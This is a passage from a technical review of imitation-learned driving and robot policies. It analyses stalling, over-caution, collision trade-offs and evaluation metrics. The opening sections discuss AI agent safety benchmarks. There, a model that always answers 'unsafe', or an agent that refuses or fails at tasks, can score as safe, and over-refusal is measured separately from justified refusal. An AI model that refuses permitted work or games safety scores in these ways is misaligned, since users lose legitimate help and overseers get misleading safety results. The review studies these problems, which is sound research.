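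Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, show what can happen without a baseline. They examined R-Judge, a test in which models read records of agents' behaviour and label each one safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score is

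F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, would give its constant answer only 0.5, the same as guessing. R-Judge tests models' judgement, not their actions, but a safety score for drivers can favour a constant policy in the same way.

An agent may also do little harm because it lacks skill. Wang and colleagues also ran AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each task they complete. Refusals are recorded separately and don't count toward the safety score, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses.

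*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) partly addresses this problem by also calculating average harm over only the runs in which the agent didn't refuse. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and causes an average harm of 0.5 in the other 20. Averaged over all 100 requests, its harm is only 0.1 (own arithmetic). The equivalent for a cloned driver would be to count violations only while the car is moving. As with violations per kilometre, the remaining cases may be easier or harder than the ones the agent avoided.

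Scoring should also distinguish justified refusals from over-refusals. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses a language model to label each refusal as one or the other. *AgentBoundary* (2026) scores utility and safety separately, but on malicious tasks a refusal can earn a high utility score if it was the right response. An agent that does nothing could therefore score well on both measures on these tasks, so their results should be kept separate from those on ordinary tasks.

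Olieslagers and colleagues pair each trap with a matched scenario that differs only in the detail that makes it right to act. In the scenario matched to the draft example, the user says yes when asked, and the agent must send the message. An agent that never sends anything fails this scenario, even though it avoids the trap.

In these pairs, Fo's caution made it slightly less useful. It passed 91% of the twins, compared with 94% to 95% for the three models with basic instructions. It also took more of the user's time, as the simulated user replied to Fo 0.42 times per run in the twins, where the answer was always yes, and to the three models 0.06 to 0.19 times. But Fo committed far fewer violations on the traps. Wajo, the company that makes Fo, designed and ran this test, and the researchers have not yet measured how well their automated grader agrees with people, so Fo's lead needs independent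 confirmation.

Matched pairs would suit driving tests well. A simulator could run the same junction twice, changing only whether a car is approaching. To pass, a driver would have to wait for the car and go when the road is clear, so an over-cautious driver that always waits would fail, as would a reckless one that always goes.

### What a report should contain

For the MetaDrive experiment, the most useful addition would be a count of runs by outcome: arrival without a violation, arrival with one, failure without a violation, and failure with one. These counts give the success rate, the share of runs with a violation, and the joint rate, and they distinguish a driver that stalls from one that crashes. The next table shows how much of this information Peng and colleagues' results already contain. The ranges and minimum shares are this report's own calculations.

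| Measure | Cloned policy | EGPO | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 57% | 85% | 86% |
| Violations per run | 0.13 | 0.56 | 1.26 |
| Runs without a violation | At least 87% | At least 44% | Unknown |
| Arrivals without a violation | 44% to 57% | 29% to 85% | 0% to 86% |
| Average speed | 15.05 km/h | 27.52 km/h | Similar to EGPO |

Every such table should include the demonstrator, as the standard for judging the clone's caution, and speed, which the other rows barely reflect.

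The table should also have a column for a parked car. If the parked car averaged 0.42 violations per run, as the stationary car did in Li, Peng and Zhou's tests, the clone would be safer, and no penalty for violations, however high, would make parking the better choice.

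## What gets a stalled policy moving, and what does it cost in safety?

In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) tested, as a worst case, a car in CARLA that held a constant speed and never braked. It stalled in none of its 100 tasks but hit another car in 71 of them. They warn that curing the inertia problem can also make collisions more likely, because the car presses the throttle more readily.

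A fix for stalling can raise the number of collisions without making the driving worse, because the car now reaches hazards it used to stop short of. Suppose a cloned policy stalls until it times out in 40 of 100 runs, collides in 20 and arrives in 40, so a third of the runs without a timeout end in a collision. If a fix removes every stall and the runs that used to stall turn out like the others, collisions rise to 33 and arrivals to 67 (own arithmetic). A fairer test of a fix is the share of runs without a timeout that end in a collision. This share is still only a rough guide, because the runs that used to stall may have been harder than the rest.

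### Predicting speed from the image

Codevilla and colleagues tried to cure inertia by giving the network a second task. Besides choosing the steering and throttle, it has to estimate the car's current speed from the camera image. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, later used the same method and write the loss as

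L = α · L_action + (1 − α) · L_speed,

with α = 0.95. The same layers process the image for both tasks, so they have to pick out things that go with moving or standing, such as free space ahead or the colour of a traffic light. The network then has less reason to rely on the speed reading when it decides whether to press the throttle.

The table gives success rates on NoCrash, in percent, without and with speed prediction.

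| Test conditions | Empty town | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 92 → 97 | 72 → 83 | 28 → 42 |
| New weather | 98 → 96 | 69 → 77 | 27 → 47 |
| New town | 60 → 66 | 42 → 49 | 12 → 23 |
| New town and new weather | 66 → 90 | 54 → 56 | 13 → 24 |

The 24-point gain on empty roads in the new town and weather is the most convincing. Codevilla and colleagues estimate that changing the random seed alone can move their standard model's success rate by about 4% on empty roads and 38% in dense traffic, so the gains in dense traffic could be due to chance.

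It is harder to tell what speed prediction does to safety, because separate collision and timeout rates were reported only for the version that has it. In regular traffic in the new town and weather, that version collided in 37% of runs and timed out in 6%. Arrivals there rose by only two points with speed prediction, so if it freed many stalled cars, as it may have done on the empty roads, most of the freed runs must have ended in a collision.

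Cultrera and colleagues criticise speed prediction for a high collision rate, which they think comes from overcompensating for inertia. The published figures are not enough to confirm this or rule it out. In dense traffic in the training conditions, the version with speed prediction collided in 56% of its runs, and the version without it failed in 72%, counting failures of every kind. Speed prediction therefore increased collisions only if more than 16% of the runs without it timed out (own arithmetic).

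Speed prediction doesn't prevent all stalls either. The policy described earlier, which timed out in 42% of its runs after training on 100 hours of data, used speed prediction.

### Hiding past motion

The simplest way to stop a policy from copying its previous action is to give it a single camera image and no speed reading, so that it can't tell what that action was. In their 2021 keyframes paper, Wen and colleagues tested single-image clones with and without a speed reading on 100 NoCrash runs in dense traffic. With a speed reading, the clone arrived in 43% of its runs, had 48 collisions per 100 runs and averaged 15.6 km/h. Without one, it arrived in 9%, had 85 collisions per 100 runs and averaged 35.2 km/h. The demonstrator cruised at 35 km/h on open road, so the clone without a speed reading must have slowed down very little.

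History dropout is a milder version of the same idea. Training randomly blanks out the policy's past images, half of the time in these tests, so that the policy can't depend on them. For a clone with a speed reading and six past images, dropout raised the average speed from 11.8 to 17.8 km/h and the number of collisions from 52 to 60 per 100 runs. The success rate rose only from 33% to 34%. Samsami and colleagues warn about this trade of safety for speed.

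Wen and colleagues had earlier tried to remove only the harmful part of the history. In their 2020 work on copycat agents, an encoder network compresses the observations into a short list of numbers, and a second network chooses the action from that list. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the demonstrator's previous action from the same list. Training rewards the encoder for producing lists that help the second network but make the previous action hard for the adversary to predict.

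Hiding everything about the previous action would be a mistake, because the previous action and the next one are usually almost identical. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action. In mathematical terms, the encoder maximises

H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ),

the uncertainty that remains about the previous action aₜ₋₁ for someone who knows both the encoder's output eₜ and the next action aₜ. During a wait at a red light, the next action is zero throttle, which already gives away that the previous one was too, so the encoder has nothing to hide. When the light turns green and the demonstrator presses the throttle, the encoder has to hide the fact that the pedal was up a moment earlier.

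This worked well on simulated robots whose input was at most a few dozen joint readings. Half-Cheetah's average reward rose from 820 to 1,250, close to the demonstrator's 1,336, and Hopper's rose from 293 to 1,086, well short of its demonstrator's. These tests measured only reward, so they don't show whether the robots made more dangerous mistakes. The researchers acknowledged that the gains on camera images were not yet significant. In the later driving tests with a speed reading, the adversarial clone arrived in 36% of its runs and had 50 collisions, while the plain clone arrived in 33% and had 52. Both differences are within the spread between training runs.

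### More weight on the moments when the action changes

The red-light wait from earlier has 300 rows, and a policy that copies the previous action gets only the last one wrong. Wen and colleagues give such rows more weight in training. They first train a small network to predict the demonstrator's next action from its past actions alone. Where this network makes a large error, the demonstrator must have reacted to something outside its own past behaviour. In the driving tests, they weighted the 10% of rows with the largest errors five times as heavily as the rest when training the clone.

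Suppose only row 300 of the wait falls in that tenth. The copying policy's error rises from 1/300, or 0.33%, to 5/304, or 1.6%. A policy that reads traffic lights well but gets three of the other rows wrong has an error of 3/304, or 1.0%, which is lower than the copying policy's. Without the weights, its error would have been three times the copying policy's (own arithmetic).

The clones in the next table drove in dense traffic, with seven images and a speed reading as input. Two of them were trained using other methods of choosing the weights. One method sorted the demonstrator's actions into six groups and gave rare groups more weight. The other, boosting, repeatedly retrained the policy with more weight on the rows it had got wrong.

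| How training weighted the rows | Success rate | Collisions per 100 runs | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 33% | 52 | 11.8 km/h |
| More for changes of action | 43% | 43 | 14.9 km/h |
| More for rare kinds of action | 20% | 26 | 9.2 km/h |
| Boosting | 3% | 19 | 1.9 km/h |

Giving more weight in training to moments when the demonstrator changes action improved both success and safety. If every run ended in an arrival, one collision or a timeout, the share of timeouts was about 15% without the weights and 14% with them (own arithmetic). Almost all the improvement would then have come from fewer collisions. A method meant to reduce stalling can also reduce collisions because copying the previous action causes problems when the car is moving too. Chuang and colleagues describe a copycat driver that tends to keep going when it meets a pedestrian and brakes late or not at all.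 Starting to brake is a change of action, so the weighting also trains the clone to stop.

The last two rows show a risk of giving extra weight to all rare actions. These two clones had the fewest collisions in the comparison, but they were much slower and arrived less often than the clone with equal weights. This may be because hard braking is also rare, so the extra weight can teach a car to brake too much.

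With very large weights, the clone learned so little from ordinary rows that it sometimes failed to keep to its lane. Weights of four, five and six all gave success rates between 41% and 43%, so the method doesn't need a precise value. Wen and colleagues also point out, but did not test, that the method would give extra weight to mistakes in the recording, such as a twitch of the demonstrator's foot, because past actions can't predict those either.

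The weighted clone arrived in 43% of its runs, the same as the single-image clone with a speed reading. In this test, the weights mainly made up for the drop in performance caused by giving the clone a history. When the researchers removed the speed reading, the history became necessary. The weighted clone then arrived in 37% of its runs, the unweighted clone in 26%, and the single-image clone in 9%.

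### Predicting the change in the action

Chuang and colleagues keep the history but control what the policy can learn from it. Their network has two parts. The memory part receives the current image and six earlier ones, and learns to predict the change in the action,

rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁.

The policy part chooses the action using only the current image and the memory part's internal features. A car waiting at a red light and a car cruising at a steady speed both have a change of zero, so recording which of the two the car is doing does little to help the memory part predict the change. During training, a barrier between the parts stops the policy's errors from adjusting the memory part, which could otherwise learn to pass on the previous action.

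The mathematical aim is to maximise I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁), the information that the memory features m add about the next action for someone who already knows the previous one. Given the previous action, knowing the next action is the same as knowing the change, so this equals

H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m, aₜ₋₁).

The second term is the uncertainty about the change given both the features and the previous action. It can't be larger than the uncertainty given the features alone, so

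I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(rₜ | aₜ₋₁) − H(rₜ | m).

The network can't affect the first term on the right, so making the change easier to predict from m raises the guaranteed minimum. The researchers acknowledge that m may still contain some information about the previous action.

They tested for copying by making a moving car appear stationary to the policy. They took moments from recorded drives when the car was moving and the policy was pressing the throttle, and replaced all the past images with copies of the current one. The plain clone came off the throttle in 41% of these cases, the clone trained with extra weight on changes of action in 23%, and the new network in 16%. This is the closest thing to a direct demonstration that images of a stationary car are enough to keep a clone stationary.

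One of their other results doesn't fit the explanation. When they trained the memory part to predict the previous action, which is information the policy should not have, the success rate in dense traffic was still 47 ± 5%, compared with 52 ± 2% for the full method and 34 ± 8% for the plain clone. A network with two parts that both received the whole history reached only 24%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having one part that receives only the current image, regardless of what the memory part learns to predict.

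### Do the cured cars crash more often?

Chuang and colleagues also tested most of the other fixes on the same benchmark and recorded how each test run ended. None of the cars had a speed reading, and all used speed prediction. The table gives percentages of test runs in dense traffic in the training town and weather, averaged over three training runs. The last column is this report's own arithmetic.

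| Policy | Arrived | Collided | Timed out | Collisions as a share of runs that did not time out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 13 | 76 | 11 | 85% |
| Seven images, no cure | 34 | 30 | 36 | 47% |
| History dropout | 36 | 45 | 20 | 56% |
| Adversarial removal of the previous action | 31 | 34 | 35 | 52% |
| More weight on changes of action | 42 | 34 | 25 | 45% |
| DAgger | 43 | 35 | 23 | 45% |
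| Predicting the change in the action | 52 | 25 | 23 | 32% |

Judging by raw collision counts, the objection looks right for every fix except the last. History dropout removed 16 timeouts per 100 runs but added 15 collisions, so almost every run that it kept from stalling crashed instead.

The last column shows how often cars collided when they didn't time out. Two of the successful fixes, extra weight on changes of action and DAgger, left this rate about the same as it was without a fix. Their extra collisions are what one would expect when cars get further along the route. Dropout made the driving itself worse, probably because a car without a reliable history can't judge how fast other vehicles are approaching. Predicting the change in the action made the driving better.

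The pattern is much the same in regular traffic, where the share is 14% for the unmodified clone, 21% with dropout, 18% with DAgger, 16% with extra weight on changes of action, and 8% for the network that predicts the change. These differences are uncertain because the timeout rates of the three unmodified clones in dense traffic had a spread of 14.5 percentage points, larger than the reduction from most of the fixes.

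In the new town, even the best cure came at a price in dense traffic. Timeouts fell from 52% to 31% and arrivals rose from 15% to 26%, but collisions also rose, from 43% to 50%. (The three figures for the uncured clone add up to 111%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

NoCrash doesn't fail a car for running a red light, so it could miss another safety problem caused by making a car more willing to go. In dense traffic, however, both fixes raised the share of light crossings made on green, from 31% for the unmodified clone to 42% with extra weight on changes of action and 66% for the network that predicts the change. A clone that reacts to the light instead of to its own motion can improve at both stopping and starting.

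### Choosing the speed from two causes

Samsami and colleagues designed the Causal Imitative Model to reduce both stalls and collisions. It uses an existing cloned driver for the route and adds a separate system to set the speed. This system compresses a bird's-eye view of nearby vehicles into 128 numbers, and is trained to make each number describe a different aspect of the scene as far as possible. It then tests which numbers have past values that help to predict the demonstrator's speed, a test that economists call Granger causality.

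Only two of the 128 variables passed. When the researchers varied each of the two and reconstructed the view, one mainly moved the cars in front and behind, and the other changed how many cars were in front. A small network then sets the speed from the last three values of each variable.

The researchers counted a run as a stall if the car was almost stationary for at least the last 15 seconds before the time limit, and as a collision if it hit another car. The table shows both as percentages of 100 tasks, for the training town and for a new one. The shares are our own calculations.

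| Policy | Training town: stalled, collided | Share of collisions without stalls | New town: stalled, collided | Share of collisions without stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0, 71 | 71% | 0, 71 | 71% |
| Existing cloned driver | 40, 25 | 42% | 30, 44 | 63% |
| Causal Imitative Model | 6, 14 | 15% | 7, 31 | 33% |
| The same, using all 128 numbers | 4, 18 | 19% | 4, 38 | 40% |
| The same, with numbers that mix several aspects | 77, 4 | 17% | 68, 12 | 38% |

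The method reduced both stalls and collisions in both towns, so curing stalls need not cause collisions. There can still appear to be a trade-off, because a stalled policy has fewer chances to collide. The version in the last row has by far the fewest collisions, but it was stuck in most of its runs. In the runs where it kept moving, it collided about as often as the full method, though that comparison rests on only four collisions in 23 runs in the training town.

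Selecting two causes instead of using all 128 numbers made little difference. In the training town, there were two more stalls and four fewer collisions per 100 tasks, which could easily be chance. Most of the improvement probably came from using a separate speed controller with a clear view of the surrounding vehicles.

The bird's-eye view leaves out traffic lights because the researchers found that their car usually had another car in front of it near a light. A car that can't detect red lights has fewer reasons to stop. The collision rate counts running a red light only when it leads to a crash with another car, so the method could be less safe than these results show.

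### Telling the car when to go

Cultrera and colleagues treat stopping as a separate decision. Before their network sets the throttle, its first stage predicts whether the car has to stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle, and passes the prediction to the second stage, which drives. They also add random noise to the speed and previous commands, so that the training data includes combinations missing from the recording and the network learns not to depend on inputs being exactly zero.

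They report that this almost eliminates inertia. But training the first stage requires a label in every row for why the demonstrator slowed down. The CARLA recordings have these labels because the demonstrator was a program that stored its reasons. Recordings of human drivers don't, so someone would have to add them. The method also depends on reading the scene correctly. As described earlier, many of the improved driver's remaining stalls at green lights seem to have come from detecting a red light that wasn't there.

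A rule applied during driving can get a stalled policy moving without retraining. TransFuser, the cloned CARLA driver from the section on measurements, uses one that makes the car creep forward after 55 seconds at a standstill. The network then receives input from a moving car, which in its training recordings usually went with pressing the throttle.

Such a rule moves the car regardless of why it has stopped, so a 20-second threshold would push it through a 30-second red light. A long threshold avoids interrupting most legitimate waits but makes every stall last longer. On the average navigation route of the original CARLA benchmark, a car driving at 35 km/h needs 79 seconds, and the time limit is 277. It could stall three times for 55 seconds each and still arrive in time, but not four times (own arithmetic). A rule can also check that the space directly ahead is empty before it moves the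 car. This protects a pedestrian on the crossing but doesn't protect the car from cross traffic.

The rule didn't eliminate blocked runs for TransFuser, though real obstructions may have caused some of them.

### Learning from the policy's own driving

Every training change described so far except DAgger uses a fixed recording. DAgger collects labels while the clone drives, which suits stalls particularly well. If the clone sits at a green light for 30 seconds, the demonstrator labels 300 rows in which the car is stationary and the correct action is to press the throttle. The original recording of the same junction has one such row (own arithmetic).

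In Wen and colleagues' experiment, DAgger made cars faster but only slightly more successful. With 120,000 labelled observations, or about three hours and 20 minutes at ten a second (own arithmetic), the clone with a speed reading went from an average of 11.8 km/h to 18.5 km/h. Its success rate rose from 33% to 35%, and its collisions rose from 52 to 60 per 100 runs. In Peng and colleagues' MetaDrive experiment, DAgger also reached the destination more often than the plain clone but had about five times as many violations. Chuang and colleagues, who used 150,000 labelled observations, found a larger gain in success with fewer added collisions.

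DAgger needs a demonstrator that can answer at any moment, which is easy for a program but tiring for a person. Methods based on takeovers require less of the demonstrator. They differ in what triggers a takeover, and the trigger determines whether they can get a stalled policy moving.

In EGPO, the demonstrator program takes over when it would be unlikely to choose the learner's action, regardless of how dangerous the situation looks. At a clear junction, the program almost always presses the throttle, so standing still should trigger a takeover just as a swerve would. The learner then gets an example of moving off, and training discourages it from needing the same help again. EGPO's driver went about as fast as the demonstrator, which fits this explanation.

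HACO's human supervisor has less reason to step in when the car waits needlessly at a junction, because the car isn't in obvious danger. This may have contributed to HACO's slow driving.

Proxy value propagation also relies on a person's takeovers. It assigns a high value to the actions the person takes and a low value to the learner's actions that led to the takeover. Reinforcement learning then spreads these values to similar moments when nobody intervened, so the learner needs no reward for progress or penalty for crashing. But if the person never takes over from a stalled car, the method never assigns a low value to standing still.

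Adding a reward for progress addresses the stall more directly. Cloning counts a failure to move off at a green light as a single prediction error, whereas under a progress reward the policy loses the reward for the rest of the route. This may be why conservative Q-learning, which also used the rewards, reached the destination more often than the cloned policy in the MetaDrive experiment, without a clear increase in violations.

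The weights in the reward affect how much safety a policy gives up to get moving. Suppose a car has stopped 200 metres before its destination and earns one point per metre, with MetaDrive's standard bonus of 10 for arriving and penalty of 5 for crashing. Staying put earns nothing. If the only alternative is to go now, with a chance p of crashing at once and otherwise completing the route, going earns 210(1 − p) − 5p on average. Going therefore beats stalling as long as the chance of a crash is below about 98% (own arithmetic). A car that can wait for a safer gap would earn more by waiting, but one that can't tell a safe gap from a dangerous one would learn to go regardless. The crash penalty would have to be more than 1,890 points to make stalling preferable at a crash risk of 10%.

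## Can a cloned policy be made safer without becoming timid?

A cloned policy can be made safer without becoming timid. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) cut the share of a cloned driver's runs with a violation from 15% to 1% on a simulated racetrack, without slowing its laps. Other ways of adding safety to cloning have had mixed results, partly because of the methods and partly because of the tasks.

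### Adding a penalty to the loss

The simplest method adds a penalty to the training loss for actions that would lead to a violation. Suppose the demonstrator takes a bend with the throttle at 1.0, but any setting above 0.8 carries the car off the track. If the copying error and the penalty are both squared distances, the loss for a throttle setting u above 0.8 is

(u − 1)² + λ(u − 0.8)²,

where λ is the weight of the penalty. The loss is smallest at u = 0.8 + 0.2/(1 + λ), which is 0.90 for λ = 1 and 0.82 for λ = 10 (own arithmetic). No finite weight brings the throttle down to 0.8. Close to the limit, the penalty hardly changes with the throttle, while the copying error still pulls it upwards. Cao and Borrelli prove that a squared penalty has this bias whenever the safety limit keeps the policy from matching its demonstrator.

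In the racing test, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 10 slowed the average lap from 5.14 to 5.21 seconds and raised the share of runs with a violation from 6% to 21%, even though a heavier penalty should bring the car closer to the limit. One likely reason is that a single network chooses the action at every point on the track, so correcting the throttle at one bend also changes how the car drives elsewhere.

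Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, had earlier used a penalty with a different shape. Their loss is

‖a − a*‖² − λ log p,

where a is the policy's action and a* the demonstrator's. A second network estimates p, the probability that the car's next state is safe, meaning that the car can still finish without a violation. This penalty doesn't vanish on the safe side of the limit. With λ = 10, it is 1.05 at p = 0.9 and still 0.10 at p = 0.99 (own arithmetic), so it keeps pushing the car away from the edge of the track.

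How cautious the car becomes depends on how well the second network recognises danger. Every state in a successful run is safe, but a run that ends in a crash can include safe states too. If a car drives normally down a straight and crashes at the next bend, labelling the straight as unsafe would penalise ordinary driving. Cao and colleagues therefore drop a state from the unsafe examples if states from successful runs surround it.

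When the policy knew the car's exact position and speed, the penalty left the average lap time about the same but made lap times vary less. With only a camera image and speed readings, the clone with the penalty completed 50 laps in a row, while the clone without it never completed more than ten. The clone with the penalty was still slower than the demonstrator, averaging 5.67 seconds a lap against 4.81, which is 18% longer by my calculation.

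The penalty is probably not the main cause of that slowness, because its weight was a tenth of what it was in the first test, where the car kept its pace. The camera clone didn't have the car's exact position on the track, which would be a reason to leave more room. A lap time for the plain camera clone would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't give one.

Some penalties include an explicit margin for uncertainty. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, trained a policy to guide a simulated drone round a circle despite random disturbances. Their penalty starts when the drone's predicted next position comes within a distance m of a boundary, where

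m = ρ / √(δ/n).

Here ρ measures how far disturbances may push the drone from its predicted state, δ is the acceptable risk, and n is the number of boundaries. With two boundaries, a risk of 5% gives a margin of 6.3ρ and a risk of 1% gives 14ρ (my calculation). Overestimating ρ or choosing a very small δ can therefore keep the drone out of space it could safely use.

In their test, the demonstrator's circle ran right up to both boundaries, so the drone had to leave the circle there to stay safe. Their plots show it cutting inside the circle near the boundaries and following the demonstrator's path everywhere else. They give no figures for the size of the detour or the time it took, so it is unclear whether the drone left more room than it needed.

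### Correcting the actions between copying steps

Cao and Borrelli's 2026 method trains for copying and safety in separate steps. After each step that copies the demonstrator, up to eight correction steps pull the policy's actions toward the nearest safe ones. In the throttle example, a copying step might move u from 0.80 to 0.85, and the correction steps would move it back toward 0.80. With enough correction, the throttle settles at the limit instead of slightly above it.

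A program looks for the nearest safe action by testing 57 actions close to the policy's choice. An action passes if the car could then brake and steer to the middle of the track without going off it during a 15-step (1.5-second) forecast. The program runs only during training, and the finished network drives without it.

The demonstrator was a planning program that raced close to the limit and often went over it. A run contained a violation if the car strayed more than 0.55 metres from the middle of the track or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the track's direction. All the clones learned with DAgger. Each then drove from 120 starting points, for up to 80 seconds or 12 laps.

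| Driver | Runs with a violation | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Demonstrator with a run-time filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain clone | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Clone of the filtered demonstrator | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Clone with a penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Clone with separate correction steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

All the lap times are within 2% of each other (own arithmetic). Even the slowest of these drivers is far less timid than the MetaDrive clone, which drove at about half its demonstrator's speed. The result shows that a fast clone can become safer without slowing down, but it provides little evidence about clones that stall.

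The penalty left about six times as many violations as the separate correction steps, but the comparison is less even than it looks. The penalty worked best at a weight of 0.1. At that weight, the correction steps left violations in 14% of runs (my calculation), so they did well only with a larger weight.

The new method also used more computation. When Cao and Borrelli gave the penalty method the same number of safety calculations, its violations fell from 21% to 6% of runs. They report this only for a weight of 10, where the penalty method had done badly before. At its best weight, extra computation might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

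The theory behind the method assumes that correcting the policy in one situation mostly changes its action in that situation. In a simple control problem where about 70% of situations needed a correction, the method worked roughly as predicted. In racing, only 6% to 7.5% of situations needed one, and at least 88% of the change in the policy's actions occurred in situations that needed no correction.

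Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that their theory's conditions don't hold in racing, and attribute the gain to the data DAgger collected. The corrections changed how the car drove during training, which led it into situations where the demonstrator's actions were safer examples to copy.

Plain clones trained from scratch on the data from one of the corrected runs had violations in 3.6% of their runs, with the same lap time. Those trained on data from an ordinary DAgger run had violations in 31%. The second rate is twice that of the original plain clones, so retraining adds a lot of variation, but the gap is still large. This gap suggests that the method may help much less when the recording is fixed, as it is in ordinary cloning.

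### Cloning only safe behaviour

A fixed recording can still be cleaned before training. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, includes a baseline that clones only the runs that stayed within the cost limit. Cao and Borrelli instead replaced the demonstrator's unsafe actions with the filter's safe ones. The resulting clone had fewer than half as many violations as the plain clone but was about 1% slower.

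The filtered demonstrator had no violations, but its clone had violations in 6.7% of runs. A clone still makes small errors of its own when the demonstrations are clean, and at the edge of the track the copying loss penalizes an error toward the wall no more than an error away from it.

Deleting whole runs can also make a clone slower. If the demonstrator's fast runs contain most of the violations, the clone learns mainly from the slow ones. The remaining runs may also come from easier scenes, which would leave the clone with few examples of getting past a hazard safely.

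### Learning from runs marked as undesirable

Sometimes nobody has recorded a safety penalty for each run, but people can identify some bad ones, such as drives that ended in an accident. *SafeMIL*, by Burnwal and colleagues, starts with 50 runs marked as undesirable and 200 unmarked runs, some safe and some not. A network learns to give each moment a penalty between 0 and 1. Training compares a random group of segments from the undesirable runs with a group from the unmarked runs, and adjusts the network to give the undesirable group the higher average penalty.

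The groups need to be large because an unmarked run may be as bad as a marked one. If only a tenth of the unmarked runs are safe, a group of 128 will still almost always contain a safe one (own arithmetic). The clone then copies all the unmarked runs, but gives much less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

The next table compares SafeMIL with a plain clone and with whichever other method had the lowest cost. A return of 0 matches a random policy, and 1 matches a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs. Excess cost is the average cost per run minus the reference policy's, so it can be negative. I calculated the second column, which compares low-cost recordings with high-cost ones.

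| Task | Return of safe recordings, as a share of unsafe ones | Plain clone: return, excess cost | SafeMIL: return, excess cost | Safest other method: return, excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d-Velocity | 85% | 0.97, 14.7 | 0.99, 1.2 | 0.97, 6.9 |
| Swimmer-Velocity | 61% | 0.87, 89.8 | 0.87, 10.2 | 0.80, 60.4 |
| Ant-Velocity | 65% | 1.00, 38.5 | 0.95, 0.9 | 0.99, 25.7 |
| Point-Circle2 | 78% | 1.08, 83.4 | 0.94, 39.2 | 0.88, 4.8 |
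| Point-Goal1 | 99% | 1.70, 10.3 | 1.46, 5.6 | 1.70, 10.3 (the plain clone) |
| Point-Button1 | 92% | 1.02, −10.7 | 0.95, −10.3 | 1.14, −15.4 |

In the first three tasks, a simulated body must move fast without breaking a speed limit. SafeMIL removed about 90% or more of the plain clone's excess cost in these tasks, and its return was at most 5% lower. In the other three, a small robot must get around while avoiding hazards or boundaries, and SafeMIL's return was 7% to 14% lower than the plain clone's (own arithmetic).

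Rival methods beat SafeMIL in two of the six tasks. In Point-Circle2, one rival had an eighth of SafeMIL's excess cost but a slightly lower return. In Point-Button1, another rival was better on both measures, and SafeMIL's highest-cost fifth of runs was worse than any other method's.

Burnwal and colleagues report a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best rival. Ratios of excess cost are hard to interpret because they depend on the reference policy. In Ant-Velocity, for example, SafeMIL's excess cost was about 30 times lower than its closest rival's. If the reference policy's own cost was 10, SafeMIL's total cost was only 3.3 times lower (own arithmetic).

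Their later method, *OSIL*, adds a prediction of future cost to the copying loss. The weight on this prediction rises when the policy's actions look less safe than the recorded ones and falls when they look safer. Burnwal and colleagues report that its safety result, averaged over the same six tasks, is nearly 2.8 times better than the best rival's, but they show the results for each task only as charts.

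In Point-Goal1 and Point-Button1, OSIL learned to avoid violations both when it received the true costs and when it had to estimate them, but it earned less reward when estimating. Its estimates only partly matched the true costs in these tasks, so some of the lost reward probably came from avoiding harmless things, which is over-caution in the sense used here.

Marking stalled runs as undesirable to prevent timidity may make it harder to learn a safe policy. When Burnwal and colleagues tried something similar in Point-Circle2 and Point-Goal1, adding low-reward runs to the undesirable set, none of the methods learned a safe policy. An agent can earn a low reward by standing still, circling or heading the wrong way, so a small set can't cover all these failures and still contain enough dangerous runs. OSIL instead relies on recordings that mostly earn high returns, and its creators name this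 reliance as a key limitation.

### Overriding the policy while it runs

A run-time filter checks each action before the machine carries it out and changes only those it classifies as unsafe. On the racetrack, the filter removed all the demonstrator's violations in 120 runs and slowed its laps by 0.9% (calculated for this report). Cao and Borrelli warn that a filter that intervenes often can take a car far from its intended behaviour. They still consider a filter a sensible fallback for their trained policy, because their guarantees cover only the situations in its training data.

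*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) adds a similar monitor to a robot arm trained by imitation to pick up and move objects. Before each movement, a network predicts the lowest safety score the arm will receive during the rest of the task. The score reflects whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and how well the gripper lines up with a possible grasp. If the predicted score is negative, the monitor adjusts the movement in small steps until the prediction is positive.

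When the researchers shifted objects by up to 5 centimetres or turned them by up to 30 degrees, the monitor raised the arm's success rate from 20–25% to 100% and reduced the number of steps it needed. The lower rates can't all be exact, because 25% of the 50 real-robot runs would be 12.5, but the improvement is far too large to be due to rounding.

This monitor avoids timidity partly because "safe" here means on course to complete the task, so an arm that never picked up the object would count as unsafe. In driving, safety usually means avoiding violations, so a filter can often satisfy its rule by stopping the car.

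The monitor's response to an alarm also matters. It wrongly flagged 1.58% of safe moments. If it stopped the arm at every alarm and false alarms were independent, about 70% of 75-step runs would end needlessly (own arithmetic). In practice, alarms come in clusters, so the true share would be lower. Ahmed and Begum also tested another monitor that detected danger almost as well but found a way back to safety only 7% of the time. Its estimates hardly changed with the arm's movement, so they didn't show which way to move the arm to correct it.

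With 50 successes in 50 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 6% (own arithmetic). The monitor also becomes unreliable when objects move further than they did in training.

### The freezing robot

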